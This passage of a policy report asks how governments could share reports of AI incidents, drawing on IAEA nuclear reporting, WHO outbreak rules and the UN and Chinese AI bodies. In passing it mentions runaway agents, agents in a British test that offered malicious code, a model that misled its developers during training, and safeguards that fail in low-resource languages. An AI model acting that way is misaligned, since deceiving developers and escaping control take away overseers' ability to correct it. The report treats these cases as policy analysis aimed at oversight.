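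AI companies share the first two motives but not the third. A disaster at one developer could bring strict laws for all of them. But OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the same customers in the same countries, so either could gain from the other's embarrassment. Both exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, but competition probably makes them more careful about what they share.

Under IRS rules, a country without a nuclear plant could also receive the reports as an observer if it promised to contribute once it had a reactor. An AI pool could make the same offer to countries without a frontier developer, but ask them to pass on their users' reports from the start.

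Rival states therefore belong to the same tiered nuclear reporting system, in which detailed reports circulate but are not published. But information about a generator fault is of little use to an enemy, and the system has never had to handle anything like working attack code. Its record is a fair guide to sharing summaries and most technical causes of AI incidents, but a weak guide to sharing details that would let someone repeat an incident.

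### Giving secrets to an international body

The IAEA handles far more sensitive material in its other main job, checking that countries do not secretly build nuclear weapons. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, who have studied how the agency obtains this material, argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019) that governments often want to expose another state's violations but keep quiet for fear of revealing how they learned of them.

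Carnegie and Carson's later book, *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), illustrates the problem with the wars in Yugoslavia. Germany released drone photographs that pointed to mass graves, which alerted Serbian leaders and allowed them to send people back to destroy the evidence. Carnegie and Carson call such losses "adaptation costs", because others adapt to what they have learned. A government could avoid such losses by announcing its conclusion without the photographs, but other governments know that states lie and would have little reason to believe it.

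An international organisation can ease this dilemma if it can keep secrets. It receives the evidence privately, has its own experts check it, and publishes only the conclusion. The tribunal for war crimes in Yugoslavia adopted rules of this type, and American officials then gave it intelligence that helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević. Carnegie and Carson found that almost half of the 106 international organisations they studied had some process for handling confidential information, according to *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of their book.

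The IAEA began to accept intelligence from its members about one another only in the years after 1991. The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* explains that for about twenty years, inspectors concentrated on the sites that governments had declared. The weakness of that approach became obvious in 1991, when inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret programme. Hans Blix, then the agency's head, told the interviewer Michal Onderco that the Americans had suggested one of the places to inspect after pictures showed unusual activity there. The equipment involved turned out to be calutrons, which are machines for enriching uranium.

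In *Nuclear Proliferation*, Carnegie and Carson (2020) measured the effect of better secrecy. They collected new data on when states had given the IAEA intelligence and analysed every known case of a country seeking nuclear weapons. They found that stronger protection for intelligence led states to share more of it, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. In Iran, for example, American intelligence let the agency insist on visiting more sites.

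The argument for small pools is that officials write every report for the least trusted reader. In the IAEA's arrangement, however, only a few of the agency's staff read the raw evidence a member submits, so in principle a body with 180 members can keep a secret as well as a body with five. An AI agency of this type could receive a file on a dangerous jailbreak, test it, and tell every country which model to stop using without explaining how the jailbreak works.

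An AI agency would need staff who can keep secrets. Carnegie and Carson describe the IAEA's protection of intelligence as surprisingly robust. Yet journalists routinely obtain the agency's confidential reports on Iran, usually within hours of the reports reaching the member states on its board. Both can be true if the raw intelligence stays with the staff and the leaks begin once a document goes to governments. But a hostile intelligence service would surely try to place someone in an AI agency, as the Stasi did at NATO.

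The agency strengthened its secrecy rules just as the Cold War was ending and Iraq's nuclear programme was causing widespread alarm. Either event could also have made governments readier to share, so it is difficult to say how much of the change came from the rules.

A country that supplies an agency's intelligence can also influence what the agency looks at. The United States gives the IAEA more intelligence than any other member, and *Briefly Noted* reports that the agency has as a result paid more attention to countries outside America's alliances, such as Iran, than to American allies such as Pakistan. An AI agency that depended on American intelligence might learn much more about failures at Chinese developers than at American ones. Even as a full member, China would then have good reason to doubt the agency's fairness.

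Secret evidence is hard for an accused state to answer, and it can damage trust in the IAEA. Jenkins, in *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices*, discusses an assessment of the Iranian case by Tariq Rauf and Robert Kelley, two former IAEA officials who regard the lack of a transparent process as a structural weakness. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing intelligence is risky for both the national services and the international body, but judges it critical to checking compliance with arms control agreements.

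The research also explains why states inform on each other, which is different from reporting their own failures. A government gains something by exposing a rival's secret reactor, but reporting an accident at home mostly embarrasses it. A promise of secrecy reduces that embarrassment but doesn't give the government a reason to report.

### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

On Monday 2 October 2017, a laboratory in Milan told the "Ring of Five", an informal network of scientists, that it had found ruthenium-106, an unusual radioactive substance, in its air filters. Laboratories in five northern European countries had set up the network in the mid-1980s, and it has since spread to 22 countries. Many of its laboratories change their filters on Mondays, and by the end of the day colleagues in Austria, Norway and the Czech Republic had found ruthenium-106 too. *Airborne concentrations and chemical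 considerations of radioactive ruthenium*, by Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues, reconstructs what happened next.

On 7 October the IAEA asked its 43 European members for measurements and for any known source. All of them sent measurements, but none declared an accident or admitted to knowing of a source, as the agency told the press on 23 November. Two days earlier, Russia's weather service had reported measuring ruthenium in the southern Urals in late September, but Mayak, a large nuclear complex in the same region, immediately denied being the source. Russian officials later suggested that a satellite with a radioactive battery had burned up in the atmosphere.

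Masson and colleagues combined more than 1,100 air measurements from about 330 locations to test the explanations. A reactor accident would have released many other radioactive substances, but the filters did not contain them. A satellite burning up would have left more ruthenium at high altitude, but mountain stations recorded less than the valleys below them, and space organisations knew of no missing satellite. The highest reading came from Romania, but the cloud was already about 600 km wide when it arrived there, so it must have come from far away. Wind models traced that air back past Mayak on 25 or 26 September.

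The material also contained tiny amounts of a second form of ruthenium that decays much faster, and the ratio of the two forms showed that the fuel had left its reactor only about two years earlier. Plants normally wait longer before they reprocess fuel. Mayak had a possible reason to hurry, because an Italian neutrino experiment had needed a very strong radioactive source that only Mayak could make. In Science News' *How a 2017 radioactive plume may be tied to Russia*, a physicist named Link, who had favoured a simpler type of source, said he suspected what had happened as soon as he saw news of the cloud.

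Masson and colleagues estimated the release at 250 terabecquerels (a unit of radioactivity), nearly 500 times the ruthenium-106 that escaped in a 1993 explosion at another Russian plant, Tomsk-7. They considered Mayak the likely source but could not prove it. A French group had taken eight soil samples at least 16 km from the complex, and only one was clearly abnormal.

Russia set up an international commission, which met twice in early 2018. According to *2017: Release of Ruthenium-106*, a statement from the European nuclear regulators' group ENSREG, the commission reached no joint conclusion, and a request to take measurements on site got no positive answer. In 2019, Rosatom, the state company that oversees Mayak, still maintained that there had been "no reportable events" at its plants (Bellona, 2019).

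That phrase could be true even if the ruthenium came from Mayak. The 1986 convention applies only when a release might matter for safety in another country, and this cloud was harmless by the time it crossed the border. A government that wants to stay silent can decide for itself that an accident falls below the threshold. AI rules will have thresholds too, and California's threshold has already excluded OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face.

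Universal membership helped in this case because the IAEA could ask Russia, as a member, about the accident and publish the fact that no one had acknowledged it. But the alarm and the evidence came from laboratories that could measure the air without a treaty or Russia's permission.

### Noticing an incident that leaves no cloud

Radioactive material crosses borders by itself and carries evidence of its origin. When an AI model fails, most of the evidence stays in the logs of the company that runs it, and a government has few ways to examine it from outside.

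The people a model targets may notice, like the maintainer who refused the malicious code in the British test. Companies that host code, websites or AI models are most like Forsmark's instruments, because they see what agents from many developers do. But they often can't tell an agent from a human intruder, and they may not know which model was involved. The State Department apparently learned only from Anthropic that a model had sent it visa applications.

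Governments can also test AI models themselves. A test can show that a model tends to deceive people or attack systems, but not that an incident took place on a particular day. This is more like studying a reactor's design than measuring radiation downwind. News reports and informants can reveal actual incidents, and the World Health Organization already follows up unofficial reports of disease outbreaks.

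None of these methods would reveal a failure that stayed inside a company, such as a model that misled its developers during training or a quiet theft of model weights. Even the company may not know about the failure, as Anthropic at first didn't know about its January incident. Finding such failures would require something like the inspections that the IAEA extended after Iraq, with outsiders examining logs that AI companies must keep. No government has offered to allow foreigners to do so. Inspections also wouldn't work for downloaded models, whose logs are scattered among thousands of users or don't exist.

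An AI version of the Ring of Five would be easier to set up. Security staff at hosting companies and testing institutes could agree to watch for a few signs of runaway agents and tell one another the same day. The original ring began with five countries and needed no agreement between governments, so an AI version could start before the argument over China's membership ends. It would detect only incidents that affected outsiders, but a developer or government that expected others to notice an incident would have a stronger reason to report it first.

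The 1986 convention also lets a country that has no nuclear activities, but borders a nuclear state outside the treaty, ask the IAEA to study how to set up a radiation monitoring system. An AI agency could similarly help officials in countries without AI developers to collect and check reports of model failures.

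## Disease outbreak reporting through the World Health Organization

Almost every government has a legal duty to report dangerous disease outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations. The duty comes from the International Health Regulations, which WHO's members rewrote in 2005 and which took effect in 2007. Before the United States withdrew in January 2026, the regulations covered 196 states, which were all of WHO's members plus Liechtenstein and the Holy See.

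A new virus can appear in any country, including one without advanced laboratories, and people may likewise first notice a fault in an AI model far from the company that built it. The country that reports an outbreak is often poor, and rich countries are usually better able to act on the report. WHO's history is therefore useful evidence of what makes governments in the Global South willing to report.

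### What a country must report

When doctors find something worrying, their government assesses it with a "decision instrument", a flow chart in the second annex to the Regulations. It asks four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

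A government must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment if the answer to any two of these questions is yes, according to WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)*. Governments must report a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, whatever the answers. Each country has a national focal point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. The Regulations define an "event" to include occurrences that only create a potential for disease, according to WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), so the duty can cover near misses.

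AI officials could use almost the same chart. In the British test of July 2026 the agents did no lasting harm, so the answer to the first question would have been no. But their behaviour was unexpected, and institutes in other countries were running similar tests, so the answers to the second and third would have been yes. Britain would have had a day to tell everyone. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face would probably have qualified too.

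The 24-hour deadline for notifying WHO starts only when officials finish assessing an event, so a slow ministry can take weeks to report it without missing the deadline. Russia, Malaysia, India, the United States and New Zealand all proposed that countries assess an event within 48 hours of their focal point hearing about it (WHO, 2023). The members left that limit out of the notification duty when they amended the Regulations in 2024. An AI rule would be better if its deadline ran from discovery, as in Ortega's proposal for AI companies.

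### Rumours and the restricted channel

WHO doesn't have to wait for a government to report an outbreak. Its staff search news reports, websites and messages from doctors, and when they find a possible outbreak they ask the government concerned to confirm it. The government must send at least a first reply within 24 hours. If it refuses WHO's offer of help and the danger is great enough, WHO may tell other countries what it knows.

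On 31 December 2019, WHO staff found a notice from Wuhan's health authorities about a pneumonia with no known cause. They asked the Chinese government about it the next day and got an answer on 3 January. The reply was late, but WHO had learned of the outbreak without formal notification from China. An AI body with the same power to question governments could ask about an unusual burst of agent activity as soon as a hosting company noticed it.

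WHO normally sends reports first to the national focal points through a password-protected website, the Event Information Site. It may publish a report once it has declared an international emergency, or if the disease is already crossing borders or the affected country can't contain it. In January 2020 it posted a report of the Wuhan outbreak on the restricted site and published a bulletin the same day. Like the nuclear reporting system, WHO has open membership but restricts access to some reports, usually for a short time.

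No well-known leak has come from the site, and one would mostly bring a government a few days of embarrassment and some lost trade. A more awkward leak came from WHO headquarters in June 2020, when the Associated Press published recordings of internal meetings in which officials complained that China was holding back data. WHO had been praising China in public at the time of the meetings. The officials had apparently feared losing what cooperation they had if they criticized China openly. An AI body would be similarly tempted to avoid public criticism of any country that has a frontier developer.

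### China and SARS

In November 2002 people in Guangdong, in southern China, began to fall ill with a new kind of pneumonia, later named SARS. The Regulations then covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China had no legal duty to report the outbreak. China told WHO of about 300 cases and five deaths on 11 February 2003, after WHO had asked about rumours. Ten days later a doctor from Guangdong checked into a Hong Kong hotel and infected other guests, who carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada.

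Officials kept understating the number of patients in Beijing until an army surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, contacted journalists in April. The government then dismissed the health minister and the city's mayor, and Beijing's count rose from 37 cases to 339.

By keeping quiet, China gained a few weeks of normal business, including the Lunar New Year holiday. It then suffered more than 5,000 cases and about 350 deaths on the mainland, travel warnings from WHO, and a loss of trust that lasted years. An early report would have told doctors in other provinces what to look for, though nobody can say how many of those cases it would have prevented.

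Canada reported its cases much more openly. WHO still advised travellers to avoid Toronto, and withdrew the advice only after Canadian officials protested. A health minister watching in 2003 could have concluded that hiding an outbreak was ruinous, but that a country would also lose money by reporting one.

Governments adopted the much broader reporting duty of 2005 because of SARS, but China was still slow to share information about Covid-19. Chinese laboratories had worked out the virus's genome by about 2 January 2020, but it became public only on 11 January. Because China was a member, WHO had an office to call and a right to an answer. Chinese membership of an AI arrangement would probably provide the same, which is more than an allied pool would have but much less than a reliable supply of reports from Chinese developers.

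### Taiwan, outside a universal arrangement

Taiwan has about 23 million people and a good health service, but no seat at WHO. The People's Republic of China took over China's seat in 1972 and regards Taiwan as one of its provinces. When SARS reached Taiwan in March 2003, American experts came to help within days. WHO sent experts only in May, after the Chinese government had agreed.

Relations between Beijing and Taipei later improved. In 2009 WHO began dealing directly with Taiwan's disease control agency under the Regulations. Taiwan also attended the World Health Assembly, WHO's annual meeting of members, as an observer from that year until 2016. The invitations stopped after Taiwanese voters elected a president whom Beijing distrusted.

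On 31 December 2019, Taiwan's disease control agency emailed WHO to ask about at least seven cases of unusual pneumonia in Wuhan, and said that the patients were in isolation. Taiwanese officials have since described the email as a warning that the disease could spread between people, since doctors would have had little reason to isolate patients otherwise. WHO replied that the email contained no such warning and that it already knew of the cases. Both descriptions fit the text. Taiwan seems to have gained nothing from sending the email, but it benefited from acting on its own suspicion. Its officials began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan that same day, and it had fewer than ten Covid deaths in 2020.

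An AI incident-reporting body open to "every state" would have to decide who counts as a state, and China would have a strong voice in that decision. If the body followed the UN model, it would probably have to exclude Taiwan or make its participation conditional on Beijing's consent. Excluding Taiwan would leave an odd gap, because it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and its engineers could easily be the first to find a flaw in the hardware that runs frontier models. An allied club could invite Taiwan without China's consent.

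### Indonesia's influenza samples

By early 2007 the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more people in Indonesia than in any other country. Indonesia had been sending virus samples to a WHO-coordinated network of laboratories that track how influenza changes and prepare strains for vaccines. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, stopped the shipments after learning that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Indonesia would have had to buy the vaccine, and in a pandemic richer countries would have bought it first.

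Other governments accused Indonesia of endangering everyone, because scientists elsewhere could no longer follow how the virus was changing in the worst-affected country. The dispute also spread from samples to reports, and in 2008 Supari said the government would no longer announce each bird flu death as it happened.

After four years of negotiations, WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. Under it, a company that receives samples from the network signs a contract. A vaccine maker chooses from a list of commitments, such as donating at least 10% of its vaccine production in a pandemic or setting aside 10% at affordable prices. The companies that use the network also pay a combined $28 million a year towards its work and helping poorer countries prepare.

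Indonesia gained a claim to vaccine for itself and every other country that sends samples. It lost some goodwill and some outside help with a virus that was killing its citizens. The gamble looked better because H5N1 did not become a pandemic in those years. When another strain, H1N1, caused a pandemic in 2009, wealthy countries had already reserved most of the vaccine, much as Supari had predicted.

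A government with an AI incident to report would rarely have as much leverage as Supari did. Only Indonesia could supply fresh samples from its own patients, whereas a developer that hears about a fault in its model can often reproduce it without the government's help. Reports from the Global South are hardest to replace when they concern local languages or uses, such as a model that gives wrong drug doses in Swahili. Most governments there could not negotiate over each report, so they would need the rules to specify from the start what they receive in return.

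### Omicron in 2021 and Ebola in 2026

In November 2021 scientists in Botswana and South Africa identified a heavily mutated form of the Covid-19 virus. South Africa reported it to WHO on 24 November and announced it the next day. Britain stopped flights from six southern African countries on 26 November, the day WHO named the variant Omicron. The United States barred most travellers from eight countries three days later. Dutch laboratories then found Omicron in samples taken before South Africa's announcement, so the variant had reached Europe before the travel bans began.

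South Africa's reporting won its scientists admiration and gave vaccine makers and hospitals everywhere an early start, but the region lost much of its summer tourist season. Think Global Health's *Could Economic Incentives Encourage Faster Outbreak Reporting?* argues that when honest reporting brings such losses, hiding the severity of an outbreak becomes economically rational. The G7 health ministers praised South Africa's work on 29 November, but several of their governments kept their travel bans in place for weeks.

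The Regulations discourage such bans. A government that goes beyond WHO's advice and significantly disrupts travel must give WHO its reasons. WHO may ask it to reconsider, but the government faces no penalty if it declines.

The same thing happened in 2026. On 15 May, Uganda confirmed a case of Ebola in a patient from the neighbouring Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), and two days later WHO declared an international emergency. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) advised countries against suspending flights or refusing entry to travellers from either country. The United States had already barred most foreigners who had recently been in the DRC, Uganda or South Sudan, and on 22 May it extended the ban to its own green card holders, according to the Sunday Times' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026). WHO's list of countries with confirmed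 infections on 22 May did not include South Sudan. ABC News' *US urges Europe to step up travel measures* (2026) reports that American officials also pressed European governments in June to tighten their rules.

By 9 June Uganda had 19 confirmed cases, most of them imported from the DRC, and one death. Canada, the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan were among the other places restricting travellers from Uganda. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said in Kampala that the restrictions punished a country that was reporting openly, according to allAfrica's *WHO Condemns Ebola Travel Restriction Against Uganda* (2026). Ugandan officials complained that WHO had made matters worse by giving joint figures for the two countries, and Tedros said WHO had since changed the practice. Uganda itself suspended flights to the DRC, so it did not object to every restriction.

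The governments that closed their borders had reason to be cautious. The outbreak had killed more than 4,000 people by October, and a minister who keeps the airports open takes the blame if the disease arrives. But border closures give the next country that finds an outbreak a reason to delay reporting it.

A country that reports an AI incident could lose access to the product, much as a country that reports an outbreak can face a travel ban. Suppose Kenya's health ministry reports that a medical model is giving dangerous advice. The developer might find it cheaper to withdraw the model from Kenya than to repair it, and Kenyan clinics would then be worse off than if the ministry had kept quiet. A country with its own AI industry would also worry that foreign regulators would ban its models after the first honest report. The American order of June 2026, which followed a single reported jailbreak,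 probably added to that worry.

### The Global Health Security Initiative

A smaller club, the Global Health Security Initiative, has worked alongside WHO for most of this period. Health ministers founded it in Ottawa in November 2001, after the attacks of 11 September and the anthrax letters in the United States. Its members are the G7 countries, Mexico and the European Commission, and WHO attends as a technical adviser. The members plan together for pandemic influenza and for biological, chemical and nuclear attacks. They also compare laboratory methods and alert one another to health threats.

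The club's most useful joint work was on detecting outbreaks. Canada already had software that searched the world's news for signs of disease, and in November 2002 it had picked up Chinese reports of an unusual flu outbreak in Guangdong. The club's Early Alerting and Reporting project combined this software with several similar systems so that analysts in the member countries could see the same signals. WHO and the European Commission later developed the idea into Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources, a system that dozens of countries outside the club now use.

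On that evidence, the club supported the universal system. It was small enough to experiment quickly, WHO took part, and members lost little by sharing the tool because it used mostly public news. Alerting the club privately also did not release members from their duty under the Regulations to notify WHO. But outsiders can't see the members' confidential exchanges, so it is hard to rule out that WHO sometimes heard late.

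Belonging to the club gave Mexico limited protection, because members could promise one another help but couldn't stop other countries from reacting. When H1N1 influenza broke out in Mexico in 2009, a Canadian government laboratory quickly identified the virus in Mexican samples, though Canada might well have helped a trading partner anyway. Several countries outside the club suspended flights from Mexico, and China quarantined Mexican travellers who had no symptoms.

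The AI safety institutes could similarly set up a shared system for detecting runaway agents, test it among themselves, and then offer it to every government. Members of such a club would need to be required to send the same basic report to both the club and the universal arrangement, so that the club doesn't draw reports away from the latter. They could still limit discussion of attack code to the club.

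### The American withdrawal and the separate deals

President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO on 20 January 2025, and his administration declared the exit complete on 22 January 2026. *US Withdrawal from the World Health Organization*, a fact sheet from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), attributes the withdrawal to WHO's handling of Covid-19, its failure to reform and its lack of independence. American officials have also accused WHO of being beholden to China. Shared membership therefore did not stop the rivalry between the United States and China, and the American suspicion that China controlled WHO became one of its reasons for leaving.

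KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2026) reports that the United States had been paying WHO about $111 million a year in dues and roughly $570 million in voluntary contributions, and that WHO cut almost 3,000 jobs, 22% of its staff, in the first half of 2025. An AI body that relied on one country for its money or its best engineers would risk similar losses if that country withdrew.

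It isn't settled whether the United States has left WHO. WHO's director-general concluded in a legal report that members have no general right to withdraw, according to Just Security. In May 2026 members agreed to suspend American voting rights from May 2027 if about $280 million in dues is still unpaid, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s*. This suggests that they still consider the United States a member. But American officials have stopped attending meetings, and the administration says that the Regulations no longer bind the United States. How the country will get international surveillance data was still unresolved in January, according to National Herald's *US completes withdrawal from WHO but ties remain unresolved*.

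The United States has responded by obtaining outbreak information country by country, and has signed health agreements with around two dozen African states since 2025. At least nine countries have also promised to send specimens and data within five days of an American request, according to *Zambia to sign revised U.S. health deal* (Zimba, 2026). The United States may pass the material to as many as ten unnamed American organisations to develop tests and treatments. The supplying country may buy these products, but only if funds are available and American needs have been met.

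The agreements provide money for the African governments' health services, and governments that refuse them can lose aid. Zimbabwe rejected its agreement in February 2026, partly because of the specimen clauses. A spokesman complained that the country would provide raw materials with no assurance of access to the results. In September the United States announced that it had ended all health aid to Zimbabwe. Zambia held out for a revised text worth $1.5 billion in American funding over five years, and its health minister said the new version contained no conditions on specimens. The version signed on 8 October may still contain some obligations, because *A Closer Look* (Patnaik, 2026) includes Zambia's agreement in a compilation of clauses on specimens and biological data.

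The United States is building a substitute for WHO in which other countries send it samples and it alone decides what to share. This is worse for the universal system than the Global Health Security Initiative, which gave its members an extra channel while they stayed in WHO. The United States could do the same with AI incidents by offering a government cheap access to frontier models in return for seeing its reports first. Many governments would find that hard to refuse, especially if a universal body offered them only membership.

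### Reports in exchange for benefits

The rest of WHO's members have tried to strengthen the common rules by amending the Regulations. The amendments, which took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025, create a higher level of alarm called a "pandemic emergency", add equity and solidarity to the Regulations' principles, and set up a mechanism to coordinate funding. WHO's *Information regarding the amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2025) acknowledges that some countries rejected the changes and that others needed another year to adapt their laws, so countries are now bound by different versions of the universal duty.

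Members also adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, by 124 votes with 11 abstentions. Its central bargain extends the idea of the influenza framework to other diseases. Countries would rapidly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would make about a fifth of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO, at least half of that as a donation.

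The annex that would put this bargain into practice is unfinished. In September 2026, negotiators were still discussing which pathogens it should cover, what a country must do when it detects one, and which laboratories and databases should take part (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). In November, WHO's members reaffirmed their aim of finishing the annex by May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*). Informal talks were continuing in Geneva in early December. Governments agreed on a duty to report in 2005, and more than twenty years later they are still arguing about what countries should get in return. An AI arrangement that postponed this question could face a similar delay.

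A fund could instead compensate countries for the harm that reporting does them. Think Global Health proposes automatic payments whenever WHO declares an international emergency, with more for poorer countries and nothing for rich ones. Fixed sums would arrive within days because nobody would have to calculate the losses. But a country that reports early and stops an outbreak before it becomes an emergency would get nothing. Botswana and South Africa might have got nothing for Omicron either, because the Covid emergency had begun nearly two years earlier. A payment for each confirmed and useful report would reward early warning better, although somebody would have to judge which reports were useful.

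A repaired AI model is much easier to share than a vaccine. In a pandemic, every dose a country donates visibly leaves one fewer for its own people, whereas a developer that has repaired a model can supply it to every country at almost no extra cost. However, the developer's engineers have limited time, and they may leave a fault in Swahili until last if most paying customers write in English. For many countries, the most valuable return for reporting incidents would be a deadline by which the developer must fix the fault or explain why it has not.

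Some governments would also want access to restricted models. A government that reports attacks on its hospitals, for example, could ask for the models that companies give only to selected defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Help with the response would matter most to ministries without AI specialists, which need someone to read the logs after an incident and tell them whether to switch the system off.

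Rules could also protect a government that reports an incident from losing access to the model. They could require the developer to give notice before withdrawing the model from that country and to keep essential services running during the notice period. A ministry could write these requirements into the contract when it buys the model, which would make them harder for public companies to ignore than WHO's travel advice has been for governments.

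## The United Nations AI dialogue and the World AI Cooperation Organization

AI has no equivalent of WHO, but by late 2026 the United Nations had created an annual meeting on AI and a scientific panel, and China had founded a separate organisation in Shanghai. Although none of the three collects incident reports, they include many governments that the allied arrangements leave out, and one of them could become the basis for a universal pool of reports.

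### What the General Assembly created

In September 2024, UN members agreed in the Global Digital Compact, a joint text on technology policy, to set up a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI. The UN General Assembly settled the details on 26 August 2025 in a resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any one country. They review existing research and publish one report a year, which may inform policy but not prescribe it. The dialogue meets for up to two days a year so that governments, companies, researchers and campaigners can discuss cooperation and share lessons.

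Neither body has a mandate to receive incident reports. The resolution does not require governments or companies to report incidents, and it creates no office to handle reports. The panel can study an incident that is already public, and a minister could describe one in a speech. Both bodies are also limited to non-military AI, so a failure in a targeting system is outside the scope of their discussions.

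The UN invited all 193 member states to the first dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. The United States took part at working level. A White House adviser spoke mainly about AI adoption and economic growth, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

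In the session on safety, which the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3* transcribes, the Costa Rican co-chair said that the world needed a common way to prove that people were following AI principles, rather than more principles. She proposed that countries agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories and "interoperable incident reporting" before the 2027 meeting. A regulator in San José could then read a French report without first working out what the French categories meant. But her proposal would not require anyone to send reports, and the OECD's common form does not require it either.

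The proposal may not have made much impression. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists AI divides, capacity and infrastructure, human rights, children, and international cooperation as the recurring themes in the official summary, and does not include incident reporting among them.

The second dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis. The co-chairs have a stronger mandate than their predecessors because the resolution requires them to consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact at the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when members may also decide whether the dialogue continues. A government that wants the UN to collect incident reports will have its best chance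 in 2027, but collecting them will require a new mandate.

### Who is left out

The scientific panel presented its first findings in Geneva. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) states that the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China had 15%, and all other countries together had 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. A club of the United States and its allies for sharing incident reports would therefore include most leading developers outside China.

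The panel also writes that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance. The number comes from *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a UN advisory body. The advisers looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 to none. They left out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions.

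The figure of 118 therefore counts the countries excluded from a sample of clubs before the Geneva dialogue existed. If both counts refer to the UN's 193 members, at most 30 countries missed the Geneva meeting, so at least 88 of the 118 attended. They gained a chance to speak, which is worth less than a vote on rules, but the figure now overstates how many governments have no part in the discussion.

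The organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first.

Incident reporting is hard to separate from building technical capacity. A health ministry with nobody who can read a model's logs will struggle to tell a fault in the model from a mistake by a nurse. The World Internet Conference found that middle-income and poorer countries were well behind rich ones in overall readiness to govern frontier AI. Only three of the countries it assessed were in the two lowest income groups, so the finding is weak for the poorest countries. Across the whole sample, stable arrangements for warning other countries about AI risks were about as rare as those for reporting incidents.

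A universal pool that only required governments to report incidents would ask them for what they ranked lower. They would want something in return, as with WHO's disease rules, and the consultation suggests that training and technical help would suit many of them.

### Medical mistranslations in Tigrinya

Between 7 and 9 million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia speak Tigrinya. The United Nations panel cites research in which machine translation into or out of the language turned smallpox into syphilis and gonorrhoea into diabetes. In a sentence telling patients that they had received intravenous antibiotics, "antibiotics" became "insecticides". The panel warns that such errors can be life-threatening, though it names no patient who was harmed.

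An evaluator in London who can't read Tigrinya would see fluent text and have no reason for concern. The developer's logs would probably show a normally completed request. Bilingual doctors and nurses are best placed to notice a problem, but most of them work in countries that would not belong to a pool of rich allies. Hospitals in Europe also treat Tigrinya-speaking refugees, so its members might hear of a few cases.

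The members of a pool of rich countries have their own reasons to want these reports. According to the panel, models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little digital text than in English. Someone in a rich country could therefore translate a dangerous request into one of those languages to get around a model's safeguards. A report from Addis Ababa that a model's safeguards had failed in Tigrinya would be a security warning for every country where people use the model.

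Researchers found the translation errors by testing and published them without any pool. Universal membership alone would not have revealed them. Clinics lack somewhere to report the errors they find and some assurance that the developer will look at them. An Ethiopian government office could receive these reports, but only a pool that also included the developer's government, or the developer itself, could do much to get the fault fixed.

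### China's organisation in Shanghai

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. He warned delegates, many of them from developing countries, of an emerging AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, ten days after the UN dialogue opened. According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

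President Xi Jinping called WAICO an answer to the call of the Global South. At the same event, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi had proposed in 2023. He also said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", as Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports. So the UN's leadership has not treated WAICO as a rival, at least in public.

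Membership grew quickly. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed the agreement on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). In November the Chinese foreign ministry announced that China had ratified it and that WAICO had 38 founding members. The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, invited more countries to join, as Mchunu (2026) reports in *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*.

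Despite that invitation, WAICO may not be universal in practice. The ministry's summary of the agreement leaves out how members will vote and who approves later applicants. Taiwan has almost no prospect of joining an organisation that China founded and hosts. The United States could presumably apply but has shown no interest.

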